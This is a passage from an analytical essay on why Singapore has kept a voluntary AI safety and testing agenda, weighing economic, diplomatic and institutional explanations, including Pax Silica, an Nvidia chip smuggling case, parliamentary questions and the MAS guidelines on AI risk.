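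The crosswalks have at least proved durable. The 2025 crosswalk came out in May, four months into the Trump administration and shortly before the administration renamed the American safety institute. It was still on NIST's public list, *Crosswalk Documents*, in 2026. A government can support reducing companies' compliance costs whether it talks about safety or competitiveness.

### The case for light rules

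A small trading state could draw the opposite conclusion from Teo's and try to attract AI companies by asking as little of them as possible. Other economies also depend heavily on trade. According to Macrotrends' *Singapore Trade to GDP Ratio 1960-2025*, which uses World Bank data, Luxembourg and Hong Kong trade more than Singapore relative to GDP, Malta trades about as much, and Ireland's trade is more than twice its GDP. None of the four is known for testing AI, though Luxembourg, Malta and Ireland are imperfect comparisons because much of their AI law comes from the European Union. Ireland became a base for American technology companies largely through low corporate taxes, and the United Arab Emirates, another trading hub, has courted AI developers with capital, energy and light regulation.

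Larger economies have also adopted the trust argument. Trade is a much smaller share of Japan's output than of Singapore's, yet Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) aims in its July 2026 plan to lead the world in shaping "trust" in AI. The plan also gives Japan's AI Safety Institute a bigger role, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). Dependence on trade is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to emphasise AI safety. Trade probably strengthens the case for Singapore's policy, but it can't be the whole reason for it.

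In practice Singapore offers companies light rules too. A company can open an office there and sell a chatbot without ever using AI Verify. A company that sells to banks may want an independent report to show them, while a start-up that is still experimenting may want to be left alone. Voluntary testing suits both, which makes the safety framing easy for businesses to accept. But it means that foreign customers can't infer much about an AI product from the fact that it comes from Singapore, and can have more confidence only in the products that somebody has tested.

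### Why loss of control fits the argument poorly

If Singapore pursued safety only to encourage adoption, it would concentrate on faults that customers notice and care about, such as wrong answers, leaked data and biased hiring tools. Most of its testing does focus on such faults. The economic explanation also accounts for some of the cybersecurity work added in 2026. Teo wants customers to be confident that AI systems are secure as well as reliable, and she told the Exchange that scams and cyberattacks were among the country's main concerns. If this explanation is right, the meaning of "safety" would change depending on what made people reluctant to use AI.

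Loss of control is a harder case. Few customers ask about it, yet Singapore put it on its research agenda.

Such research is also hard for a small country to justify economically. Suppose a S$10 million project would reduce the expected worldwide damage from loss of control by S$1 billion. Singapore produces only about half a per cent of world output, so if the benefits were spread in proportion to output, it would receive about S$5 million, half of what the project cost. If it spent the same S$10 million on making AI dependable in its own hospitals and banks, most of the benefit would stay in Singapore.

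A serious accident anywhere might make people distrust AI everywhere, including well-tested products in Singapore. But this gives every country the same economic reason to act, and the largest investors in AI a much stronger one, so it does little to explain why Singapore in particular took an interest. A better defence of the economic explanation is that Singapore has mostly hosted discussions of loss of control, which costs far less than doing the research. It would still need to explain what Singapore gains from hosting. Some of the benefit may be commercial, if researchers and companies see the country as a serious place to work on AI, but a government can sell assurance services to banks without bringing Chinese and American scientists together.

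## The diplomatic explanation: a small state between larger powers

A government that wants Chinese and American scientists at the same meeting has a good reason to talk about safety. Researchers from a rival country may be unable to accept an invitation to discuss national security, which raises the question of whose security is meant, but almost anyone can accept an invitation to discuss how to keep AI systems under control. Diplomacy might therefore explain why Singapore kept the word "safety" and why it hosts discussions of loss of control, which the economic argument explains poorly.

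Much less evidence supports the bolder version of this explanation, that Singapore gains influence over the larger powers by doing so.

### Tran's theory of technological swing states

The bolder version comes from Ha-Chi Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). Tran, of the London School of Economics, takes the term "swing state" from American politics, where it describes a state that neither party can count on. A technological swing state has real technical capacity and close ties to both the United States and China, but it can't impose rules on either. Her argument is roughly this:

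1. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model produces its outputs, and companies and governments have commercial and strategic reasons to keep what they do know private.
2. Rival powers therefore cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises.
3. Authority passes to the institutions that test, certify and audit AI systems and decide what developers must disclose.
4. A capable state that both sides trust can provide these services.
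5. That state gains influence over the rules.

Tran compares this shift in authority to the regulation of medicines. Regulators have approved drugs without fully understanding how they work, relying on clinical trials, disclosure and monitoring after sale. Singapore's application tests take the same approach. Changi General Hospital and its tester checked whether the hospital's summaries were right without knowing why the language model produced them.

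Singapore can help check a bank's chatbot, but it is harder to see how a small state could verify what two great powers most want to know about each other's AI. Suppose the United States and China each promised not to release a model that could autonomously attack a power grid. A neutral tester would need access to both sides' unreleased models, good methods for drawing out their abilities, and some way to know that neither side had supplied a weakened version. Singapore's known agreements don't give it early access even to American models. Certifying that a developer had followed sound procedures wouldn't show that the promise had been kept, because a careful developer could still release such a model.

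### Selective alignment

Tran calls Singapore's strategy "selective alignment", which means cooperating with competing powers on particular subjects without joining either camp. The strategy has three parts. Singapore keeps several partners in each field so that no single partner can easily coerce it. It makes agreements about specific tasks, such as cybersecurity or digital trade, that carry no wider commitment. It also connects groups of countries by translating between their rules, as IMDA did when it matched AI Verify to American guidance.

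Her other two cases, South Korea and India, follow different strategies:

| | South Korea | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Delay and hedging | Selective alignment | Normative intermediation |
| Source of leverage | Chips that both powers need | Data infrastructure and credible procedures | Ties to many different groups of countries |
| Method | Puts off commitments that are costly to reverse | Cooperates subject by subject | Changes how others define the problem |
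| Result that Tran cites | US waivers for Korean chip plants in China | Industry groups' use of its governance framework | Development language in the G20's 2023 summit and later talks |

South Korea delays because its choices are expensive to undo. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, yet it is an American ally and its chipmakers' plants in China use American equipment. When the United States tightened its export controls, Seoul negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep those plants supplied. A chip plant costs billions to replace. Singapore can commit early because it can revise a testing framework or add a research partner fairly cheaply.

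India focuses on the purpose of AI governance. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion from precaution and security toward development and inclusion. Singapore instead turns existing principles into procedures that a company can follow.

The results in the table are uneven. South Korea got something concrete from Washington, although American officials signalled in 2025 that they might take it back. For Singapore, Tran mostly cites its presence in important forums and others' use of its frameworks. She also argues that Singapore's certifications acquire regional authority because so much of Southeast Asia's data passes through its networks. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a Vietnamese bank can send its data through Singapore without following AI Verify's recommendations.

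Selective alignment is also hard to disprove, because an agreement with Washington counts as a task-specific partnership and an invitation to Chinese scientists counts as keeping several partners. Tran acknowledges that she doesn't offer a full causal theory or assume that the three governments chose their strategies deliberately. Her account describes Singapore's behaviour well, but it doesn't establish that Singapore kept its safety programme to gain influence.

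### Relying on other countries' models

Josephine Teo made a more modest argument at the second Exchange in May 2026, one that doesn't require Singapore to influence anyone powerful. A small number of companies and countries hold most of the world's advanced AI capability. Other countries may come to rely on systems that they don't control and can't fully inspect. If one fails, officials in those countries may not know how it works or how somebody else decided who could use it. Teo concluded that governments need their own technical experts, without whom "we are sunk", and that small countries should work with like-minded ones to influence international norms.

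Technical expertise helps a country inspect a model, but it doesn't guarantee access to one. In June the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Singapore's testers could do nothing about this.

Being able to test models makes it easier to cope with losing access to one. Suppose a hospital uses an American model to summarise medical reports and loses it overnight. If the hospital has built a test from 100 past reports with known answers, it can run a replacement on the same reports and soon see whether it makes more mistakes. Without such a test, the hospital would have to stop using AI or use a replacement without knowing how well it works.

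Teo (2026), in *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit*, similarly advised companies to find out what they would do if a provider's service disappeared. She said they should choose products for performance, affordability, security and resilience, and care less about whether a product comes from "country A or country B". Buyers can follow this advice only if they can measure those qualities, which gives Singapore another reason to develop tests.

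Building everything at home is not a realistic alternative. In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit*, Teo (2026) warned against a narrow idea of sovereignty in which each country tries to own its chips, models, data and applications. Developers have downloaded Singapore's own SEA-LION model more than 200,000 times, but AI Singapore built at least one version on Google's Gemma, so even a national model can depend on an American company.

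The dependence argument explains the testing programme better than Tran's theory does. A country that buys its AI from abroad needs people who can test it, whatever Washington or London calls its own institute, and those people are more useful when suppliers are less predictable. But nearly every country depends on foreign AI, and few have a safety institute. Singapore shares this motive with much poorer and less well-organised states, so its money and capable agencies must also be part of the explanation.

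### Scientists, neighbours and the Indian summit

The Exchanges, which drew both Chinese and American researchers, fit selective alignment best. Singapore's work in ASEAN is less dramatic and perhaps more useful. The bloc has a guide and a working group on AI governance and ethics, and a programme on AI governance and safety testing. Teo told her Jakarta audience that ASEAN had adopted "broadly the same approach" as Singapore, which often prefers principles to detailed rules while the science is changing. Singapore published its framework first, so it may well have influenced its neighbours. But voluntary principles would appeal to 11 governments with very different laws even if Singapore had never suggested them.

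At the panel in Jakarta, Teo used aviation to explain how countries with different data laws can still work together. Two countries may agree to allow flights, but the agreement is useless if the aircraft's door doesn't fit the airport's boarding bridge. ASEAN members have already agreed on contract clauses that let companies exchange data across borders even though national laws differ. Singapore also wants to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together. Tran describes this kind of connecting work, which benefits a small trading state whether or not the great powers pay attention.

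Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair in 2027, and safety is not its top priority. Teo put wider use of AI by small businesses, workers and governments first, then shared resources such as language models and governance toolkits, and then data flows and aligned approaches to governance. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) also described adoption as a major priority. When Prime Minister Lawrence Wong received the chair's gavel in November 2026, the headline aims were a single market and closer energy and digital links (CNA, *Singapore to push for single ASEAN market, closer energy and digital links*, 2026).

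IMDA's parent ministry has been talking to developers about labels for AI applications, similar to nutrition labels, to show users what a product is and isn't suitable for. Teo wants to discuss the idea with other ASEAN countries and expects any label to be voluntary at first. If several of them adopted a Singaporean label during 2027, that would be better evidence of Singapore's regional influence than another well-attended conference.

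India hosted its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. On a panel about global AI safety that month, Teo endorsed Yoshua Bengio's hope that every country could be "at the table, not on the menu". She said that trying to confine AI to one's own shores gives "a false sense of security", and mentioned insurance schemes as a possible way to give model developers better incentives. Her remarks fit Tran's distinction between the two countries, since India, as host, could choose the themes, while Singapore talked mainly about tests and tools. But a minister's appearance on a panel shows little more than interest.

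### Closer to Washington on chips

Singapore is not equally close to both powers. In December 2025 it was one of seven countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration, part of an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. It was the only signatory from Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2025). MDDI (2025) described the Declaration as non-binding. The ministry's permanent secretary for development, Chng Kai Fong, represented Singapore, so the ministry responsible for AI safety also handles this part of the relationship with Washington.

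The initiative grew quickly. The Declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF. The Philippines had joined in April, but it and Singapore were still the only Southeast Asian members at the time of the June summit, according to Asia Society (2026).

That summit produced a separate statement on AI, which 35 countries signed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Singapore appears to have signed, since Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that all the initiative's members did. The statement is easy to reconcile with voluntary testing, but would be harder to reconcile with compulsory testing if Singapore later wanted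 to introduce it.

Washington may also ask its partners to choose between it and China. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* on a draft American letter warning the signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. If the United States sent and enforced such a letter, selective alignment would become much harder, because an agreement on one subject would restrict Singapore's choice of partners on another.

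The clearest practical test of Singapore's position is a criminal case about AI chips. American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, and prosecutors in Singapore allege that several people lied to obtain servers containing Nvidia chips and then sent them on to China. One of the accused, Alan Wei Zhaolun, pleaded not guilty (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*).

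Four companies also face charges. Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). On 12 November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*).

The reported charges include fraud, false representation and money laundering. Because these are ordinary offences, Singapore can act against a trade that Washington wants to stop without presenting itself as enforcing American export rules. It can fairly tell Beijing that it would prosecute anyone who lied to a supplier. Singapore also has a commercial interest in the case, because American companies might stop selling it advanced servers if they expected the servers to be diverted.

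Taiwan overtook China as Singapore's largest trading partner in 2025, a change that Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan linked largely to AI, semiconductors and technology, according to Devaraj (2026), in *S’pore to deepen integration, widen external ties as ASEAN chair in 2027*.

The second Exchange met five months after Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and more people from Chinese organisations contributed than in 2025. Singapore sided with Washington on supply chains without losing its scientific contacts with China, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for Tran's account.

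### Hosting and brokering

Singapore knows how to broker an agreement between governments with conflicting interests. Its diplomat Rena Lee chaired the negotiations for the United Nations High Seas Treaty, which member states adopted by consensus in 2023. Devaraj reports that the treaty came into force on 17 January 2026, after more than 80 countries ratified it.

Nothing comparable has come out of the AI meetings, where no government accepted an obligation. A broker gets the parties to accept something they would otherwise have refused. Tran cites no case in which the United States or China changed its AI policy because of Singapore, and none is publicly known.

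The United States and China don't need Singapore to talk to each other. They arranged an AI dialogue in 2026, apparently without its help. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that their relations on AI were getting worse. A wider divide makes a go-between more valuable, but it can also make each side more suspicious of anyone friendly with the other.

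Singapore's influence could be real but slow. If American and Chinese officials try to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, they may use definitions that their scientists discussed in Singapore. That would be worthwhile, and researchers could check for it by looking for the Consensus's terms or test methods in official documents. Until such a document appears, it is safer to credit Singapore only with hosting the discussions well.

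Balakrishnan's claims are fairly restrained. He told the Milken Institute's conference in October that there were "rich pickings for middle and small powers" that build bridges and offer solutions, but he said it had become harder to agree on rules that every country follows. His aim for ASEAN is defensive: he wants it to avoid becoming "an arena for contestation between the superpowers". A government could reasonably pay for scientific meetings to keep open its contacts on both sides, even if it never expected to change either side's policy.

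### Why Washington had little reason to object

Singapore kept talking about safety while the United States was telling other governments to regulate AI less. This was less risky than it looks, because the agenda requires very little of American companies. Testing is voluntary, most of the responsibility falls on the businesses that deploy AI, and American companies help to steer the AI Verify Foundation. Testing can also bring American developers customers, for example by giving a Singaporean bank the confidence to use their models.

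The American complaint is mainly about restriction. At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He did recognise some dangers involving critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, The National reported. Singapore was working hard on both at the time.

The technical relationship also predates the present administration. The director of NIST took part in the first US-Singapore dialogue on critical and emerging technologies in October 2023, according to The White House (2023). In June 2024 Teo and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, led a discussion about AI with companies and officials from both countries, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2024). American officials would therefore have risked several years of practical cooperation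 by quarrelling over the word "safety".

Singapore's good relations with the United States don't show that it defended its safety framing against pressure, because its programme wasn't strict enough to test this. Singapore didn't require American developers to hand over their models for testing before release, or block any that failed. If it had, Washington would probably have complained, and a developer whose model was blocked might have left such a small market.

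Chinese participation in the Exchanges is more likely to cause trouble, but the meetings' weakness as diplomacy is an advantage here. The draft American letter concerned frameworks that governments join. The scientists came to Singapore as individuals and signed nothing on behalf of their countries, so it is difficult to demand that any government withdraw.

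## The institutional explanation: voluntary rules and political continuity

Companies in Singapore have no general legal duty to use AI Verify, the test kits or the governance frameworks. Perhaps the agenda survived because it imposed too small a burden for anyone to attack it.

Companies can ignore a voluntary framework without penalty, so those that dislike it have no reason to pay lobbyists to fight it. A government that lost interest in the programme would have no statute to repeal, and closing it would be embarrassing and save only roughly S$10 million a year.

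Binding rules can be weakened after they pass, as Colorado's were. In 2024 the state passed the first comprehensive American law on high-risk AI, which required developers and deployers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It later replaced the law with a narrower one that does not mention discrimination. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that observers saw the change as a response to industry complaints and to a federal order that threatened to withhold funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Singapore's frameworks are voluntary, so they have given nobody a comparable reason to complain.

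But a program that is easy to maintain won't necessarily survive. The American and British institutes also relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and both governments still changed the institutes.

### Members of Parliament want more rules

Much of the domestic pressure on MDDI has come from people who want more regulation. In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou, of the governing People's Action Party (PAP), asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with its governance framework. In its reply, MDDI (2026) did not describe an audit. It said testing standards were still developing and that it would update its policies as those standards matured.

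In May, Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked what would turn the framework for agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) promised to keep monitoring how each sector used agents, but did not say what would prompt that change. In September, Cassandra Lee of the PAP asked about compulsory disclosures for chatbots in sensitive areas such as healthcare. MDDI (2026) called its existing guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and did not commit to going further.

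In November another PAP member, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what its owner had authorised it to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards before deciding whether it needed a national registry, as AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported.

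These questions suggest that ministers would gain little support in Parliament by weakening the programme. They also make it hard to attribute the lack of binding rules to Parliament, and it looks like the government's own choice.

### One party, one ministry and no frontier developer

Singapore's agenda may have persisted because the same party has stayed in power, the same ministry promotes and oversees AI, and the country has no frontier developer of its own to lobby against safety work.

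The PAP has governed since 1959. Lawrence Wong became prime minister a week before IMDA designated the AI Safety Institute in May 2024, and the general election of May 2025 fell between the first Exchange and the publication of its report. Neither event interrupted the work. Josephine Teo has been the minister throughout, so the programme has never passed to a rival.

A comparison of the six countries that set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024 gives a rough test of two of these conditions:

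| Country | Governing party changed after the institute opened | Home of a frontier developer | Kept "safety" in the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes, in 2025 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes, in 2024 | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | No |
| United States | Yes, in 2025 | Yes, several | No |

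Political continuity fits five of the six cases. The exception is South Korea, which elected a president from another party but kept its institute's name. The British case is also less clear than it appears in the table, because Peter Kyle renamed the institute only three months after signing a memorandum on AI safety with Singapore. The same minister in the same government changed course. Continuity in Singapore explains why no rival overturned the policy, but not why the PAP wanted it. With 87 of the 97 elected seats in Parliament, the party could easily have dropped the word "safety".

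Combining promotion with oversight is a less convincing explanation for the agenda's persistence, because Britain and the United States did it too. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American centre to the Department of Commerce. In March 2026 MDDI announced a programme to help 10,000 enterprises become fluent in AI, in the same week that PAP members called for stronger safeguards, according to *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026) in the party's publication, Petir. *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026) reports that in May Teo announced both industrial-scale AI deployment and stronger governance of autonomous systems. The arrangement does affect what kind of safety work Singapore does, because officials with both jobs will naturally prefer tests that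 help companies adopt AI. The drawback is that no regulator is responsible only for AI safety, so nobody in government has the sole job of arguing for caution.

The absence of a frontier developer fits all six cases if Google DeepMind counts as British. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's supercomputers, cloud services and universities but names no domestic frontier developer.

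Lobbying may not explain this pattern, however. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. President Trump rejected the idea, according to *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026). At least in public, the developers were more cautious than their government, though they might still lobby against a particular bill. Foreign developers can lobby in Singapore too, and some of them help steer the AI Verify Foundation.

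A more likely reason is that governments with frontier developers come to see them as strategic assets in competition with other countries, while Singapore has no such company to protect. Six countries are too few to show which explanation is right.

### Do voluntary frameworks work?

None of this shows whether Singapore's frameworks are effective, since a programme can last for years without achieving much. The main criticism, from Prabhakar and colleagues, is that the approach depends heavily on voluntary adoption and creates no penalties or general right of redress.

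If an employer buys a hiring tool without testing it and the tool is biased against women, a woman the employer rejects has no claim under the governance framework, even if the employer ignored the framework entirely. She would have to rely on a separate law, and she would first have to suspect that the software was at fault.

Prabhakar and colleagues also give the best reply to this criticism. A government can update a voluntary framework more quickly than a statute, and can use one to guide companies before anyone agrees on binding rules. IMDA, for instance, expanded its framework for agents four months after releasing it. In July Teo said that the errors and safety issues arising from agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). A legislature that set detailed requirements for agents in January 2026 could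 easily have chosen the wrong ones.

This is a good reply for agents but a weaker one for hiring tools, where the fault is easier to define and testers already have a recognised threshold. It also becomes weaker as the technology matures, so a government that still gives the same reply in five years will need a better reason.

Voluntary guidance can also serve as a trial run for regulation. In July MDDI told Parliament that guidelines for particular sectors "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policy. Singapore has done something similar in cybersecurity. CSA introduced the Cyber Trust mark as a voluntary certification in 2022 and has since made it compulsory for owners of critical infrastructure. But regulators can't learn much from voluntary guidance unless they know who follows it.

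Very little is public about how widely companies use Singapore's voluntary frameworks and testing schemes. The assurance pilot and the Sandbox had tested about 30 applications by May 2026. That is few compared with the 10,000 enterprises MDDI wants to help, although many of those will use AI for tasks that need little testing. A compendium also covers companies that put the 2019 framework into practice. John, Panachakel and S.P. (2025), in *Navigating AI Policy Landscapes*, describe it as a set of successful cases, so it can't show how many companies tried the framework and gave up, or never tried it.

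The MDDI replies to Parliament described above do not include the number of companies that follow the ministry's frameworks. The share could be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and the case for compulsory rules would be very different at each level. IMDA already collects figures on how many companies use AI, so it could ask the same companies whether they test their AI systems.

### Where Singapore does legislate

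It would be wrong to conclude that Singapore avoids binding rules. It has no general AI law, but it legislates against particular harms, whether or not AI causes them:

| Measure | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Deepfakes and other manipulated content showing election candidates | Passed in 2024 |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Scams and other online crimes | In use by the police |
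| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Online abuse | Passed, but MDDI still called it "upcoming" in February 2026 |
| Workplace Fairness Act | Unfair employment decisions, including those made with AI tools | Passed, but MDDI still called it "upcoming" in July 2026 |
| Guidelines on AI Risk Management, from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Risks from financial institutions' use of AI | Issued in October 2026, with the first expectations applying from October 2027 |

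The four acts deal mostly with what people do with AI or with the results of using it, so none of them would require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. MDDI told Parliament in July that the need for regulation depends on how companies deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. These criteria are sensible, but MDDI attached no threshold to any of them, so a company that sells a hiring agent can't use them to work out whether it will face new duties next year.

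The MAS guidelines come closest to regulating AI itself. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI. Boards and senior managers must take responsibility for AI risks, and institutions should manage those risks from a system's development to its retirement. A bank remains accountable for AI it buys from somebody else, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). As in IMDA's framework for agents, the company that uses the system is responsible for it.

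MAS guidelines are stronger than a voluntary framework but weaker than a statute. Breaching them is not in itself an offence, but MAS licenses and supervises the banks, and can consider whether a bank observes the guidelines when it assesses the bank's risk. A bank that ignores them can therefore expect questions from its supervisor, whereas a bank that ignores IMDA's test kit may never be asked about it.

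They also took longer. MAS opened its consultation in November 2025 and issued the final text eleven months later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls and capabilities from 7 October 2028. The process will have taken almost three years, mostly to give institutions time to prepare.

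Banks put up little resistance to the guidelines. According to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026), MAS reported "strong support" in the consultation for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, by Rajah & Tann Asia, explains that banks, insurers and capital market firms had also contributed to the accompanying toolkit. This is some evidence that Singapore can impose firmer expectations without a backlash, at least on companies that are used to close supervision and help with the drafting. But banks that helped to write the guidance were unlikely to find it too burdensome, so their support is little indication of how strict it is.

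### What Teo's aviation comparison implies

Teo compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026, amid the calls for a slowdown. According to AsiaOne, she argued that air travel could grow only because passengers trusted the many standards and regulations behind it, and that AI would eventually need "similar set-ups".

Taken literally, this is a promise of law, because airlines must follow safety regulations. Some later statements also suggest a move towards law. At the United Nations that month, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called for common rules and testing standards and raised the possibility of a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). In October the government said it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that, among Singapore's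 neighbours, Vietnam has designated official categories of high-risk AI and Malaysia has begun consulting on an AI governance bill.

The rest of Teo's post was more cautious. She wrote that safeguards for advanced AI were "still taking shape" and would need more research and testing. For now, she proposed ways to test and assure AI systems, better technical capabilities for evaluating advanced models, and practical guidance for organisations. None of these requires legislation. Nine days earlier, her ministry had declined to commit even to compulsory disclosures for chatbots, a far smaller step than an aviation-style regime. Lau's answer in November, which put industry and standards first, followed the same approach.

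So the comparison is better evidence that Teo expects binding rules eventually than that she is preparing any now. If they come, they will probably start with a narrow set of uses, partly because Singapore, which has so far accredited five testing firms, doesn't have enough testers for anything broader. If each of the 10,000 enterprises in MDDI's programme had one application tested, and each test took 150 hours, as one did in the pilot, the work would take 1.5 million hours and occupy more than 800 people full-time for a year. If only high-risk applications had to be tested, and they made up 5 per cent of the total, about 40 people could do it.

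A law could also be milder than the aviation comparison suggests. Japan's AI Promotion Act, in force since September 2025, lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that it includes no fines for companies. A similar act would let MDDI find out which companies test their systems, without the confrontation that penalties might bring.

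### Why binding duties would be the first real test

So far the Singaporean government has not had to choose between AI safety and its other goals. A binding requirement would force that choice. If every hiring tool needed an independent test before sale, some foreign vendors would leave, and small businesses would complain that they had lost a cheap product. IMDA would receive those complaints while trying to persuade the same businesses to use more AI. American developers might object if the requirement applied to their models, and the US government might support them.

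Other governments have responded to this kind of pressure in different ways. Colorado narrowed its AI law, while the European Union kept its AI Act but revised the schedule for several duties on high-risk systems. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which combines support for industry with duties on companies, took effect in January 2026, a year after its enactment. Imposing a duty that cost companies money, and keeping it after they objected, would be much better evidence of Singapore's commitment than another ten years of voluntary kits.

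A smaller test will come in October 2027, when MAS will start expecting banks to meet the first part of its guidelines. It also plans to consult the industry that year on further guidance for AI agents. By then some banks will probably have found an expectation they would rather not meet, and MAS, which set up an institute in 2026 to speed up the adoption of new financial technology, will have to decide whether to insist on it.
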